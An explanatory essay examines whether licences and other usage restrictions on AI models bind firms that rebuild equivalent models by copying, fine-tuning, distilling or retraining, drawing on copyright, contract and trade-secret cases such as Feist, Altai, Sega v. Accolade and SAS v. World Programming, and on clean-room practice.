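# Can Usage Restrictions on an AI Model Bind Capabilities That Others Rebuild?

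## What a restriction on a model attaches to

Companies that develop AI models usually limit what other people may do with them. These limits, called *usage restrictions*, may be set out in a licence, in terms of service that customers accept before using the model online, or in a responsible-use policy that lists forbidden purposes. They also include controls on who holds the model, as when a developer keeps it in-house or a government restricts its export. Whatever form the restriction takes, the developer has less power over people who can make a similar model than over people who need that particular one.

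Suppose a developer releases a model for interpreting aerial photographs under a licence that forbids military use. A second firm wants to identify vehicles on a battlefield, so it trains its own *functionally equivalent* model, meaning one built separately that performs the same tasks about as well as the developer's, whatever its internal design. Does the licence bind the second firm?

Whether a legal restriction binds the firm depends largely on how it built its model. The restriction has to attach to something, such as a promise the firm made, a text or file it copied, a secret it took, or an invention it used.

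### Weights, and four routes to the same capability

A current AI model consists of a program and a set of learned numbers called *weights*. The program, often quite short, specifies the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, using the weights, which number in the billions in a large model. The weights start as random values. Training repeatedly feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the model can do the task. Engineers don't set the weights by hand, and two training runs that start from different random values end with different weights even when the finished models behave alike.

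Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A customer who uses the model through a website or a programming interface receives only its answers. Some developers let anyone download the weights, usually under a licence. Models released this way are called *open-weight models*.

A firm that wants what an existing model can do has four ways of getting it, here in order of distance from the original:

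1. **Copying the weights.** The firm downloads the file, or steals it, and runs the same model.
2. **Modifying the weights.** The firm starts from the original numbers and trains further on its own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. The new model keeps most of what the old one had learned.
3. **Distilling from outputs.** The firm sends the original model a great many questions and trains a different model on the answers. It never touches the weights.
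4. **Retraining from know-how.** The firm collects its own data and trains from scratch, relying on knowledge of how to build such a model. That knowledge may come from published papers or from the heads of engineers who have done it before.

Real products can mix these. A firm that starts from one developer's open weights and then trains on the answers of another developer's model has modified the first model and distilled the second. The general skill an engineer brings to a new employer is know-how, but a folder of the old employer's files is not.

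### Four legal tools

A developer that objects to a rebuilt model can look to copyright, contract, trade secret or patent law. Copyright covers original works of authorship, including program code. Contract law enforces promises, but only against the people who made them, a rule called *privity*. A *trade secret* is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The law protects it against *improper means* such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, no matter how they came by it.

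The four differ most on *independent creation*, which means making something similar without copying the earlier work.

| Legal tool | What it protects | Whom it binds | Is independent creation a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Original expression in a fixed form | Everyone | Yes, a complete one |
| Contract | Whatever the parties promised | Only those who agreed | Not as such; it depends on what the promise forbids |
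| Trade secret | Valuable information that its holder keeps secret | Anyone who gets or uses it by improper means | Yes |
| Patent | The invention that the patent claims | Everyone in the country that granted it | No |

Whether a contract restricts rebuilding a model depends on what the customer promised. A customer who builds a different model from scratch does not break a promise not to copy the original, but does break a promise not to build any competing model. The contract does not bind someone who promised nothing.

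A developer can also bring several of these claims at once, and a defence to one may not defeat the others. The law firm Reed Smith makes this point about clean-room rewriting, in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. A careful clean room can defeat a copyright claim, but it gives no protection if the new code uses somebody's patented invention or if the team obtained trade secrets by improper means.

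### Ideas and expression

Copyright is the tool with the most case law on rebuilt software, but section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes or embodies it. Copyright protects only the expression, meaning the particular words, images or code. In its report on the 1976 Act, the House committee noted a worry that copyright in a program might extend to the programmer's methods, and answered that under section 102(b) copyright can cover the expression the programmer adopted but not the processes the program carries out.

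*Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case about telephone books, shows how much this leaves free to copy. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published a directory of its own subscribers with about 7,700 listings. Feist published a larger directory covering 11 service areas. It offered to pay each local company for its listings. Only Rural refused, and Feist used Rural's listings anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fake entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists.

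Rural could show that Feist had copied from its directory, but it still lost. To win, Rural had to prove that it owned a valid copyright and that Feist had copied elements of the directory that were original to Rural. It failed on the second point because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody creates, and the Court found nothing original in listing them alphabetically.

Rural had argued that Feist should have gone door to door or run a telephone survey to gather the same facts itself. Some older decisions supported that view under a doctrine called "sweat of the brow", which treated copyright as a reward for the labour of compiling. The Court rejected the doctrine, reasoning that copyright exists to promote the progress of knowledge and that later authors may build on the facts and ideas in earlier work. A large AI model can be very expensive to train, but under *Feist*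 that expense alone does not give the developer any copyright in the model.

The case also distinguishes two defenses against a claim of copying. One is independent creation, meaning that the defendant did not copy. The other is that the defendant copied only what the law leaves free. Feist could not have claimed the first, and won on the second. A firm accused of rebuilding a model may want to use either defense, and each requires different evidence.

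### What makes a work derivative

A copyright owner controls adaptations of a work as well as copies of it. Section 101 of the U.S. Copyright Act defines a *derivative work* as "a work based upon one or more preexisting ...", such as a translation, film version, abridgment, or "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". A loose reading of "based upon" would cover much of human culture, and would certainly cover a model that somebody built after studying another one.

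Courts read the statutory definition of a derivative work narrowly. In *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered updates that Rimini wrote while selling support for Oracle's business software. The updates worked only with Oracle's PeopleSoft, but Rimini maintained that thousands of its files contained none of Oracle's code. The trial judge held that the updates were derivative works because they could not be used with any other software. The appeals court rejected that test. Judge Bumatay reasoned that every example in the statute, such as a translation, incorporates some of the original's expression. A work that depends on an earlier one is therefore not derivative unless it also incorporates some of it.

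Incorporation need not be word for word. The court compared two video-game cases to show what counts. In one, a distributor sold extra levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D. The level files contained none of the game's artwork and only referred to the artwork on the player's disk. The levels were still derivative works because they continued the game's story, with its characters, mood and setting. The other case concerned the Game Genie, a device that sat between a Nintendo cartridge and the console and changed single bytes of data as they passed. Although the device was useless without a Nintendo game, it was not a derivative work because it incorporated none of the game's expression.

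Under the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.15 Copyright Interests—Derivative Work*, the earlier work must also be copyrightable. Program code written by engineers easily meets this condition, but it is doubtful that weights do, because an automatic procedure sets them and no person chooses them. If weights fall outside copyright, a fine-tuned model is not a derivative work of the original weights in the statutory sense, however much of them it contains and whatever the licence calls it. If weights do qualify, fine-tuning looks like a plain case of adaptation. Distillation would still be harder to classify, because the new model contains none of the old one's weights and a court would have to find some nonliteral expression that had carried over through the old model's answers.

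### Independent creation and its proof

Independent creation defeats a copyright claim because of what "original" means in copyright law. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court explained that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The work need not be new. If two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, both poems are original and each poet can hold a copyright.

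The Court took the example from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al.* (1936). In that case, playwrights were in a dispute with a film studio, which had filled the record with older works containing the same dramatic incidents, apparently to show that the play was not new. Hand replied that copyright, unlike a patent, does not require novelty. If a man who had never come across Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* were by some magic to compose it afresh, he would be its author, and others could not copy his poem, though they could still copy Keats's. Hand added a corollary that matters for rebuilt models, which is that a copyright owner has no claim against a later author who did not take from the work. A patent is harder to obtain, but its owner also has a right against independent inventors.

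Courts seldom see such a case. The parties usually dispute whether the defendant worked independently. Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of copying, such as an eyewitness or a confession, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule*, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a plaintiff raises a presumption of copying by proving that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements. The companion instruction, *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, defines access as a reasonable opportunity to see, hear or copy the work before making the later one. A plaintiff with no proof of access can still succeed if the similarity is too striking to be explained by coincidence.

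The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that the similarity has another cause. The commentary to the instruction on copying cites a 1971 case in which the defendants had seen the plaintiff's jewelled pin and made pins that obviously resembled it. The appeals court accepted that this was strong circumstantial evidence of copying, but still upheld a finding that the defendants had designed their pins independently.

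Proof of copying does not establish infringement by itself, either. In *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit considered whether Led Zeppelin had copied the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from a song called "Taurus". The court said a plaintiff must prove both copying and unlawful appropriation, which means that the defendant took enough protected expression to make the works substantially similar. It also discarded its old "inverse ratio" rule, under which a plaintiff with strong proof of access could show less similarity. Led Zeppelin won even though the jury had found that the band had access to "Taurus".

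Dropping that rule helps anyone who builds in a field where everyone has seen everyone else's work. Access to open-weight models is close to universal, since any competent engineer can download the file. Under the old rule, that access alone would have made the plaintiff's case easier. Now the plaintiff must rely mainly on similarity. Long runs of identical weights would be hard to explain except by copying, because separate training runs produce different weights. Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence, because two firms that train on much the same public text with much the same published methods will tend to get similar models. Hand had already observed in *Sheldon* that a defendant's denial becomes more believable when other sources would have served as well.

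Copying from an intermediate work does not make a defendant's work independent either. In *Enter. Mgmt. Ltd. Inc. v. Construx Software Builders, Inc.* (2023), the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant's chart was an independent creation if he had copied a work other than the plaintiff's registered chart. The Ninth Circuit held that this was wrong, because someone who copies from a derivative work also copies the original, to the extent that the copied material came from it. By the same reasoning, a firm that copies a fine-tuned version of a model could not call its work independent just because it had never opened the original file, assuming again that copyright covers the file at all.

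### Rights against one party and rights against everyone

A contract can restrict the use of material that copyright does not protect. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a licence in the box that limited what buyers could do with the data. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings on the internet for paying users. After *Feist*, the listings themselves were unlikely to be protected by copyright. But in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that such licences were enforceable on the same terms as other contracts, and Zeidenberg was in breach.

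Zeidenberg had argued that federal copyright law displaces such a state-law contract claim, a doctrine called *preemption*. Judge Easterbrook replied that a copyright is "a right against the world", whereas a contract generally affects only its parties. A stranger who picked up the disc in the street would owe ProCD nothing under the licence. Thomas Field, in *When Easy Cases Make Bad Law*, agrees with the result on preemption but thinks this reasoning doesn't adequately support it. But Rub (2020) studied four decades of opinions and found that most federal appeals courts have followed ProCD's approach.

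The same reasoning applies if the product is a model instead of a disc. Company A trains a model and licenses it to company B, which promises not to use it for military work and not to train a competing model on the model's answers. Company C signs nothing. If B breaks either promise, A can sue B for breach of contract without showing that the model contains any copyrightable expression. A has no such claim against C, even if C does what B promised not to do.

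Suppose next that B passes the weights to C. C still has no contract with A, so A needs a right that binds people who never agreed to its terms. Copyright would bind C if the weights qualify for it. Trade secret law might too, if A had kept the weights confidential and C knew that B was breaking a duty by handing them over. A patent on some part of the model would bind C whether or not B was involved. If A was careful, it will have tried to prevent this situation by requiring B to have C accept the same terms before delivering the weights. If C accepts, it makes its own promise, which A or B can enforce, depending on how they drafted the clause.

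## The IBM PC clones and the clean-room cases

A company that has promised nothing and builds its own product may still have to prove that it did not copy someone else's. Makers of personal computers faced this problem in the early 1980s. They settled on a method called the *clean room*, which is still a standard way to prove this.

### Copying what the IBM PC did

IBM released its Personal Computer in 1981. Anyone could buy most of the parts, including the Intel 8088 processor, and Microsoft was free to sell the operating system to other manufacturers. The main thing a rival could not buy was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program of about eight kilobytes stored on a chip. The BIOS starts the computer and then handles requests from other programs, for example to read a key from the keyboard or a block of data from a disk. Another company's machine could run software written for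 the IBM PC only if its BIOS handled the same requests in the same way.

IBM printed the whole BIOS listing in its technical manual, but copyright still covered the code, and IBM pursued companies that copied it. Corona, Eagle and Handwell settled and had to write replacements. The Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS* quotes an interview in which David Bradley, the IBM engineer who wrote the BIOS, said that using it as protection against clones was an afterthought. He thought Compaq, Phoenix and others soon showed how easy that protection was to work around.

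Compaq announced its first computer, a portable that ran IBM PC software, in November 1982. Its lawyers had warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project, so Compaq split the job between two people. One read IBM's BIOS code and wrote down what it did. The other, who had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from those notes.

Phoenix Technologies went further because it planned to license its BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one and expected IBM to sue. A former Phoenix programmer, writing on the mailing list classiccmp (2004), recalled that the company looked for people who had never opened the IBM manual or written code for Intel's processors, and found them among programmers of a Texas Instruments chip. They received an "interface specification" listing such things as the points at which other programs call the BIOS and the tables of characters it must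 display. People new to Intel chips were also unlikely to write code the way IBM's programmers had, and the former Phoenix programmer had heard that the resulting code did look odd. According to Advent of Computing (2019), a podcast on the history of computing, there was only one such programmer, and Phoenix kept a trail of memos containing all the information that person had access to.

IBM sued neither company over its BIOS, so no court ruled on what they had done.

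### The procedure and what it proves

Lawyers have since written the method down. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a guide from a legal research institute, describes arrangements of varying strictness. A full version works like this:

1. A specification team, sometimes called the dirty team, studies the original and describes what the new product must do. The description leaves out the original's code and anything else that the writers must not see.
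2. A monitor stands between the two teams and reads the specification before it crosses. If it contains forbidden material, the monitor sends it back for the specification team to rework. The monitor also screens the writers' later questions and the replies.
3. A writing team with no exposure to the original builds the product from the specification. The company may question each member about past jobs first, and any AI tool they use must not have learned from the protected material.
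4. The company keeps records of who joined or left each team, with dates, and of every document that crossed. Team members sign assurances that they followed the rules.

Developers keep clean-room records to rebut a circumstantial case of copying built on access and similarity. If the new code's programmers had no access to the original, they cannot have copied it. Any similarity must then have come from the specification, the demands of the task, or chance.

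No general rule of copyright or trade secret law requires a clean room. The Sedona Conference notes that a company can prove independent development without one, and that having one is not conclusive. Not having one is still a risk. In 2020, a federal court in Florida let a plaintiff's expert cite the lack of a clean room to rebut the defence's expert. A clean room that fails to keep out protected material may not help either. In a 2014 case cited in the Sedona commentary, a chip company hired outside firms to draw new layouts and circuit diagrams, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, found too much evidence of contamination to credit the effort.

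### NEC v. Intel: a clean room as an experiment

A company can also run a clean room after finishing a product, to find out where its similarities to another company's product came from. NEC did this in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989), a U.S. district court case about microcode. Programmers give a processor instructions such as "move this number from one place to another". Each instruction may take five or ten smaller steps inside the chip, and microcode is the program that specifies those steps.

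NEC's V20 and V30 chips ran the same instructions as Intel's 8088 and 8086. *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023) recounts that NEC had copied Intel designs before. The companies had signed a licence in 1983. NEC also had a licence to Intel's patents, so the dispute was over copyright. NEC asked the court to declare that its microcode did not infringe, and Intel counterclaimed.

Hiroaki Kaneko, the principal creator of NEC's microcode according to earlier findings in the U.S. District Court's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1986), had studied Intel's microcode before he wrote his own. Intel argued that the two programs shared errors, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Shared errors are a traditional sign of copying, like Rural's fake listings. NEC replied that the hardware left its engineers little choice.

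To test that explanation, NEC hired an outside engineer to write microcode from the relevant hardware and specifications, without giving him either company's code. Tech Monitor reported at the end of the trial that NEC thought the new code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. If an engineer who could not have copied Intel's routines still wrote similar ones, the similarity in NEC's product was weak evidence that Kaneko had copied them.

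Judge William Gray found the experiment compelling. He had already ruled that microcode is a computer program and that copyright covers it. NEC had objected that many of Intel's sequences were too short and obvious to be original, but Gray answered that any poem, novel or program can be chopped into uncreative pieces. He left how many ways there were to write each routine to the infringement stage, where NEC had to show the constraints. He concluded at that stage that the similarities were mostly in the shorter routines and that the routines' function explained them. He compared Intel's microcode with the version in NEC's finished chips, although NEC's early internal versions had been closer to Intel's.

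Intel would have lost in any case, because some of its licensees had sold chips without the copyright notice that the law then required. But the finding of no infringement mattered more to the industry because, as Tech Monitor noted, it meant that companies could lawfully make processors functionally equivalent to someone else's.

The experiment didn't prove that Kaneko had worked independently. It supported the defence that won *Feist*, that anything taken was free to copy.

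### Altai: replacing stolen code

The dispute in the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) began with plain copying. Computer Associates (CA) sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests for whichever of three operating systems the customer used. Altai sold a rival scheduler and wanted it to run on a second operating system. In 1984 it hired Claude Arney, a CA programmer, who brought the ADAPTER source code with him, knowing that this violated his employee agreements. He used it to write a component called OSCAR, about 30 percent of which came from ADAPTER. The trial judge accepted that nobody else at Altai knew Arney had copied the code.

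CA found out about the copying in 1988 and sued. James Williams, who had recruited Arney, asked him which sections he had taken but did not look at the ADAPTER code. On a lawyer's advice, Altai then locked Arney's copy away and excluded him from the project. Williams gave eight programmers who had not worked on the old OSCAR a description of the operating-system services that the scheduler needed. They took about six months to replace the copied parts. Altai shipped the result, OSCAR 3.5, to new customers and gave it to old ones as a free upgrade.

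Altai accepted liability for the earlier version and paid $364,444. The remaining dispute was over OSCAR 3.5, in which CA could no longer point to copied lines. CA argued instead that the new program still had ADAPTER's structure, meaning how its modules fit together and what information they pass to one another.

Altai won on its rewritten program, OSCAR 3.5, even though the trial judge assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER when it made the program. The Second Circuit proceeded on the same assumption, so the outcome depended on whether the two programs were similar in anything that copyright protects.

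### Abstraction, filtration, comparison

Copyright in a novel can extend beyond its wording to a detailed plot, and the Second Circuit agreed that copyright in a program can extend beyond its code to its structure. The hard part is separating structure that counts as expression from structure that is only an idea or a method. In 1986 another appeals court, in *Whelan v. Jaslow*, had treated a program's overall purpose as its one idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The Second Circuit thought this far too simple, because a program consists of many smaller programs, each of which may have an idea of its own. It set out a test with three steps:

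1. **Abstraction.** The court takes apart the older program, the one that somebody has allegedly copied. It starts from the lines of code and works up through the modules and their connections to the program's general purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level the court removes what copyright does not protect. That includes ideas, arrangements that efficiency dictates, features that outside circumstances dictate (such as the hardware, or other programs that this one must work with), and material in the public domain.
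3. **Comparison.** The court compares whatever remains with the newer program, and asks how important any copied part is to the older program as a whole.

Suppose a company sells a program called Duedate, which sends reminders to people with overdue library books. A rival writes Bookback to do the same job.

| Part of Duedate | Also in Bookback? | What the court does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding borrowers who are late | Yes | Removes it as an idea |
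| Sorting loans by due date before checking them | Yes | Removes it, because efficiency dictates it |
| Reading records in the format of the library's card scanner | Yes | Removes it, because the scanner dictates it |
| A calendar routine from a public code exchange | Yes | Removes it as public domain |
| Twelve modules for twelve invented types of borrower, linked in an elaborate sequence | No | Keeps it and finds nothing similar |
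| The wording of the code | No | Keeps it and finds nothing similar |

A customer might well think the two programs are much alike, but a court would exclude everything they share before comparing them. If Bookback had the same twelve modules in the same sequence, Duedate's owner would have a case even if the programs shared no code. Bookback's owner would then argue that the twelve types are a method of managing borrowers and should also be excluded. The Second Circuit admitted that the exact limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear".

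Philip Greenspun, a programmer who has written about the test, gives the example of a program for a large company, which will probably store its data in a relational database and query it in SQL, the standard language. A court should filter out these choices because the customers demand them.

The court's second reason for disregarding efficient structures was that similarity between them is about as consistent with independent creation as with copying. If there are only a few efficient ways to do a job, programmers working separately will often arrive at the same one. Gray had reached much the same conclusion from NEC's experiment.

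Filtering left little of ADAPTER protected. The operating systems dictated the list of services that both programs requested, and the organisation charts were too simple and obvious to count. None of the code was similar. A few of the lists of information passing between modules resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they contributed too little to the program for copying them to infringe. CA and some of its supporters warned that companies would stop investing in program design if rivals could take so much of it. The Second Circuit saw some merit in this argument but rejected it because, under *Feist*, effort alone does not entitle a work to copyright.

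### The claim that the rewrite did not remove

CA had also sued for theft of trade secrets. The trial judge thought that federal copyright law displaced this claim, since it seemed to rest on the same copying. The Second Circuit at first agreed but changed its mind on rehearing. A trade secret claim of this kind requires a breach of confidence as well as copying, which makes it different from a claim of copyright infringement.

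The eight programmers had never seen ADAPTER, but the company had known about the theft when it set them to work. The Second Circuit reasoned that OSCAR 3.5 might be free of CA's protected expression and still contain CA's secrets. It also told the trial court to consider whether Williams should have been suspicious of the original version of OSCAR. He knew CA's programs in general terms, and Arney, who wrote OSCAR in the next office, had come to him with questions several times a day.

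A specification that passes on only ideas and methods can therefore comply with copyright law and still violate trade secret law. A secret method is still a secret after the specification team rewords it, and the programmers who work from the specification will use it unknowingly. The Sedona Conference therefore recommends that the specification neither contain the outside company's protected information nor derive from it. It suggests, as one safeguard, tracing every requirement to a public source or to something the developer had already documented.

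CA never got a ruling on whether OSCAR 3.5 used its trade secrets, because it had sued too late. Texas law governed the claim, and in 1996 the Texas Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing starts to run even if the victim has not discovered the theft.

### Copying on the way to a new program

Compaq and Phoenix could read IBM's code in a manual, but most companies publish only machine code, which people cannot easily read. To learn how such a program works, an engineer usually has to disassemble it, or translate it back into a readable form. Disassembly makes a copy, so a company may copy a rival's entire program while writing its own, even if the new program contains none of the rival's code.

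The Ninth Circuit considered reverse engineering in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, disassembled the code, and looked for what the games had in common. They then wrote a manual that described what a cartridge must do to work with the console but contained none of Sega's code. Accolade's programmers used the manual when writing their own games.

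The trial judge ordered Accolade to stop selling its Sega-compatible games. According to Microprocessor Report (1992), she said that Accolade could have "peeled" the chip to examine its circuits, or worked in a clean room, but had chosen to disassemble Sega's software instead. The appeals court thought she had misunderstood what a clean room does. Programmers in a clean room need a specification, and somebody had to disassemble Sega's games to find out what it should contain.

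The Ninth Circuit agreed with Sega that an intermediate copy can infringe even if nothing from it reaches the final product. But Accolade could rely on *fair use*, a defence in American copyright law that excuses some unauthorised copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. The court held that disassembly is fair use if it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected ideas and functions and the person doing it has a legitimate reason. Otherwise a company could keep others from using unprotected ideas simply by selling its program as machine code.

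Accolade's games gave people a reason to buy a Genesis, but the product in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) competed with Sony's console. Connectix sold a program that let people play PlayStation games on an Apple computer. While developing it, the engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS and ran it alongside their own unfinished software to see how it behaved. The finished product contained a BIOS that Connectix had written, and no Sony code.

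Sony objected that Connectix had made more copies of the BIOS than it needed. The Ninth Circuit replied that a rule against extra copies would only force engineers to use a slower method to reach the same ideas, which copyright does not protect. It accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but regarded Connectix as a legitimate competitor. Sony's copyright in the BIOS did not give it control over the market for machines that play its games.

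In both cases the copying happened during development, whereas *Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned copied lines that stayed in the finished product. When Google built Android, its phone system, it wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to use the commands they had already learned. Each Java command has *declaring code*, which specifies its name and inputs, and *implementing code*, which carries it out. A command for finding the larger of two numbers must have the declaration that programmers expect, but there are many ways to write the comparison. Google wrote its own implementing code and copied about 11,500 lines of declarations.

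The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the declarations, and held 6–2 that the copying was fair use. Justice Breyer emphasised that Google had taken only what it needed to let programmers apply their existing skills on a new platform. The copied lines made up 0.4 percent of the Java interface code at issue. In dissent, Justice Thomas criticised the majority for not deciding whether the code was protected, and thought Google had destroyed much of Oracle's market.

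A company that sells access to a rebuilt AI model could rely on the majority's reasoning if it kept the original's command names so that customers would not have to rewrite their software. Its case would be weaker if it had also copied the code behind the commands.

### How the builder got access

These rulings allow a company to write a new program that does what an older one does and sell it to the older program's customers. They help a company much less if it obtained the older program improperly.

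*Atari v. Nintendo*, a 1992 Federal Circuit decision reproduced by Digital Law Online, concerned Nintendo's console, which accepted only cartridges containing a particular lock program. Atari tried to work out the program from the chips and failed. Its lawyers then obtained the source code from the U.S. Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari needed it for litigation. The court agreed that reverse engineering can be fair use, but held that the defence requires an authorised copy, which Atari did not have. Atari's own lock program also contained more of Nintendo's program than it needed to work. The court upheld an order against Atari.

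A company can also agree not to do things that copyright law allows. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, and neither Accolade nor Connectix had to defeat a contract claim to win its appeal. If either had accepted a licence forbidding reverse engineering, its opponent could also have sued for breach of contract.

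## SAS Institute v. World Programming: a licence against a functional clone

World Programming, a British company, accepted a licence for SAS Institute's software that banned reverse engineering, then built a competing clone. SAS, which is based in North Carolina, sued in England in September 2009 and in the United States in January 2010. Courts in both countries examined the same clone and the same licence. None found that the clone infringed SAS's copyright in its program, but they disagreed about whether SAS could enforce the licence.

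### Matching the program without its code

SAS sells a large system for statistical analysis. Its customers write scripts in a language that SAS devised. A company with years of scripts would have to rewrite them before it could switch to a competitor whose software didn't run that language. In 2003 World Programming set out to sell a product, WPS, that would run the scripts unchanged and give the same results.

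World Programming's programmers never saw SAS's source code. They worked partly from SAS's published manuals, which describe in great detail what the system does but give almost no information about how it works. Between 2003 and 2009, they also bought twelve copies of the SAS Learning Edition, a cheap version for people learning the language. It worked like the full system but only on limited amounts of data. To install it, a user had to click "Yes" to a licence that allowed use for "non-production purposes only" and prohibited reverse engineering.

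According to Lord Justice Lewison's judgment in *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (2013), World Programming's programmers used these copies to run the same scripts through SAS's program and WPS, compared the outputs, and changed WPS where they differed. Until November 2009, their testing software ran the comparisons automatically. They also used the Learning Edition to find details that the manuals left out and to generate American zip code data that they put into WPS. They wrote WPS in Java and later translated it into C++. World Programming's expert compared parts of the WPS code with SAS's code and found them very different, which SAS's expert said he would have expected.

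Distillation works in a similar way, except that training makes the changes automatically.

### What European law leaves free

The English trial judge referred questions about the European Union's Software Directive, which bound British courts at the time, to the Court of Justice (CJEU). The directive protects the expression of a program but not the ideas and principles behind it. In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the CJEU held that source code and machine code are forms of expression, but that a program's functions, its programming language and the format of its data files are not. The court reasoned that if copyright covered functions, companies could monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress.

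The court cautioned that a rival could infringe if it obtained the code that handles the language or the file format and used it to write similar parts of its own program. The court also left open whether the SAS language or file format might qualify as a work in its own right under the EU's general copyright directive.

The Software Directive also limits what a licence can forbid. Anyone with a right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works, to find out the ideas behind it, while loading, running or storing the program as they are entitled to do. Any contract term that forbids this is void. The CJEU explained that this rule stops copyright owners from using licences to control ideas that copyright does not protect. The user must not infringe the program's copyright while doing so, but World Programming had only watched the program run.

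SAS also argued that World Programming could not rely on a right to study the program if it had no right to run it for that purpose. The licence allowed customers to run the Learning Edition only for non-production purposes, and the trial judge had found that World Programming's use was not for such purposes. Lewison, writing for the Court of Appeal, read the European ruling as distinguishing the acts that a licence permits from the purposes for which it permits them. On that reading, a customer who may run a program to learn the language may also run it in the same way to find out how a competing product should behave. SAS could still limit the acts themselves, for example by restricting use to one workstation at a time.

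It also did not matter that several employees had used copies on which only one of them had clicked "Yes", because the Court of Appeal held that the customer was the company. The court would have resolved any doubt about the licence against SAS, because SAS had offered its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

European law is stricter about decompiling, which makes machine code readable, as disassembly did in *Sega*. A user may decompile a program without permission only if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs. The user may not use what they learn to develop a program whose expression is substantially similar. World Programming had not decompiled anything, so its case did not depend on this exception.

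SAS did slightly better with its claim over its manuals. World Programming's manual infringed SAS's copyright by reproducing some of the wording in SAS's manuals, and World Programming withdrew it. But the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that writing a program from a manual copies the manual. Lord Justice Lewison compared this to cooking from a recipe, which does not infringe the copyright in the recipe book. The court dismissed SAS's appeal in November 2013, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in July 2014.

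### The same licence in North Carolina

The licence specified North Carolina law, although both sides in the English case had treated that law as the same as English law. The EU directive did not apply in American courts. In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*, Judge Wilkinson (2017) wrote the opinion for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina. World Programming argued that two terms in the licence were ambiguous, but it did not dispute that the licence was a valid contract or what it had done with the software.

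World Programming argued that "reverse engineer" in the licence meant recovering the source code, which it had not done. The Fourth Circuit consulted dictionaries and found a broader meaning, which was to examine a product to learn how it works, usually to make something similar. The licence separately banned decompiling, so World Programming's reading would have made the ban on reverse engineering redundant.

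World Programming also argued that programmers use "production" to mean a setting where software is running a business or open to the public, not one where they develop and test it. The court preferred the ordinary meaning, making goods for sale. World Programming had used the Learning Edition to make a commercial product, so it had breached this term too.

World Programming argued that its victory in England should have settled the matter. The Fourth Circuit disagreed because the English ruling on the licence rested entirely on the directive, which had no equivalent in North Carolina. The American case also concerned only American sales.

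### Can copyright law override a licence term?

American copyright law often allows reverse engineering as fair use, as it did for Accolade and Connectix. The Fourth Circuit enforced SAS's contractual ban on reverse engineering without discussing whether federal law preempts, or overrides, such a ban. Other courts have divided on that question. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and a state law can also be preempted because it conflicts with another part of the Act.

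In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a ban on decompiling. Vault sold copy-protected discs to software publishers. Quaid analysed the protection and sold a program that defeated it. Vault's licence prohibited decompiling and disassembly, and a Louisiana statute declared such terms enforceable. The court held that this part of the statute conflicted with the Copyright Act, which gives people who own a copy of a program a right to copy and adapt it. Without the statute, Vault could not enforce its ban.

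*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* favours licensors. The case concerned commercial republication, but the Seventh Circuit's reasoning that a contract binds only its parties can also support a ban on reverse engineering.

The Federal Circuit enforced a licence ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Harold Bowers packaged the licence with the add-on tools he sold for a computer-aided design program. Baystate, a competitor, obtained the tools and released a product with similar features. The majority upheld the jury's finding of breach and held that the Copyright Act did not preempt the claim. It distinguished *Vault* as a case about a state statute, whereas Bowers relied on a private agreement.

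Judge Dyk dissented on this point. He accepted that two companies could negotiate away the right to reverse engineer, but objected to letting a seller abolish it by printing a term on every package. He thought that enforcing a term every buyer must accept has much the same effect as the statute in *Vault*. The term would bind everyone who lawfully bought the product, which weakens the argument in *ProCD* that contracts affect only their parties.

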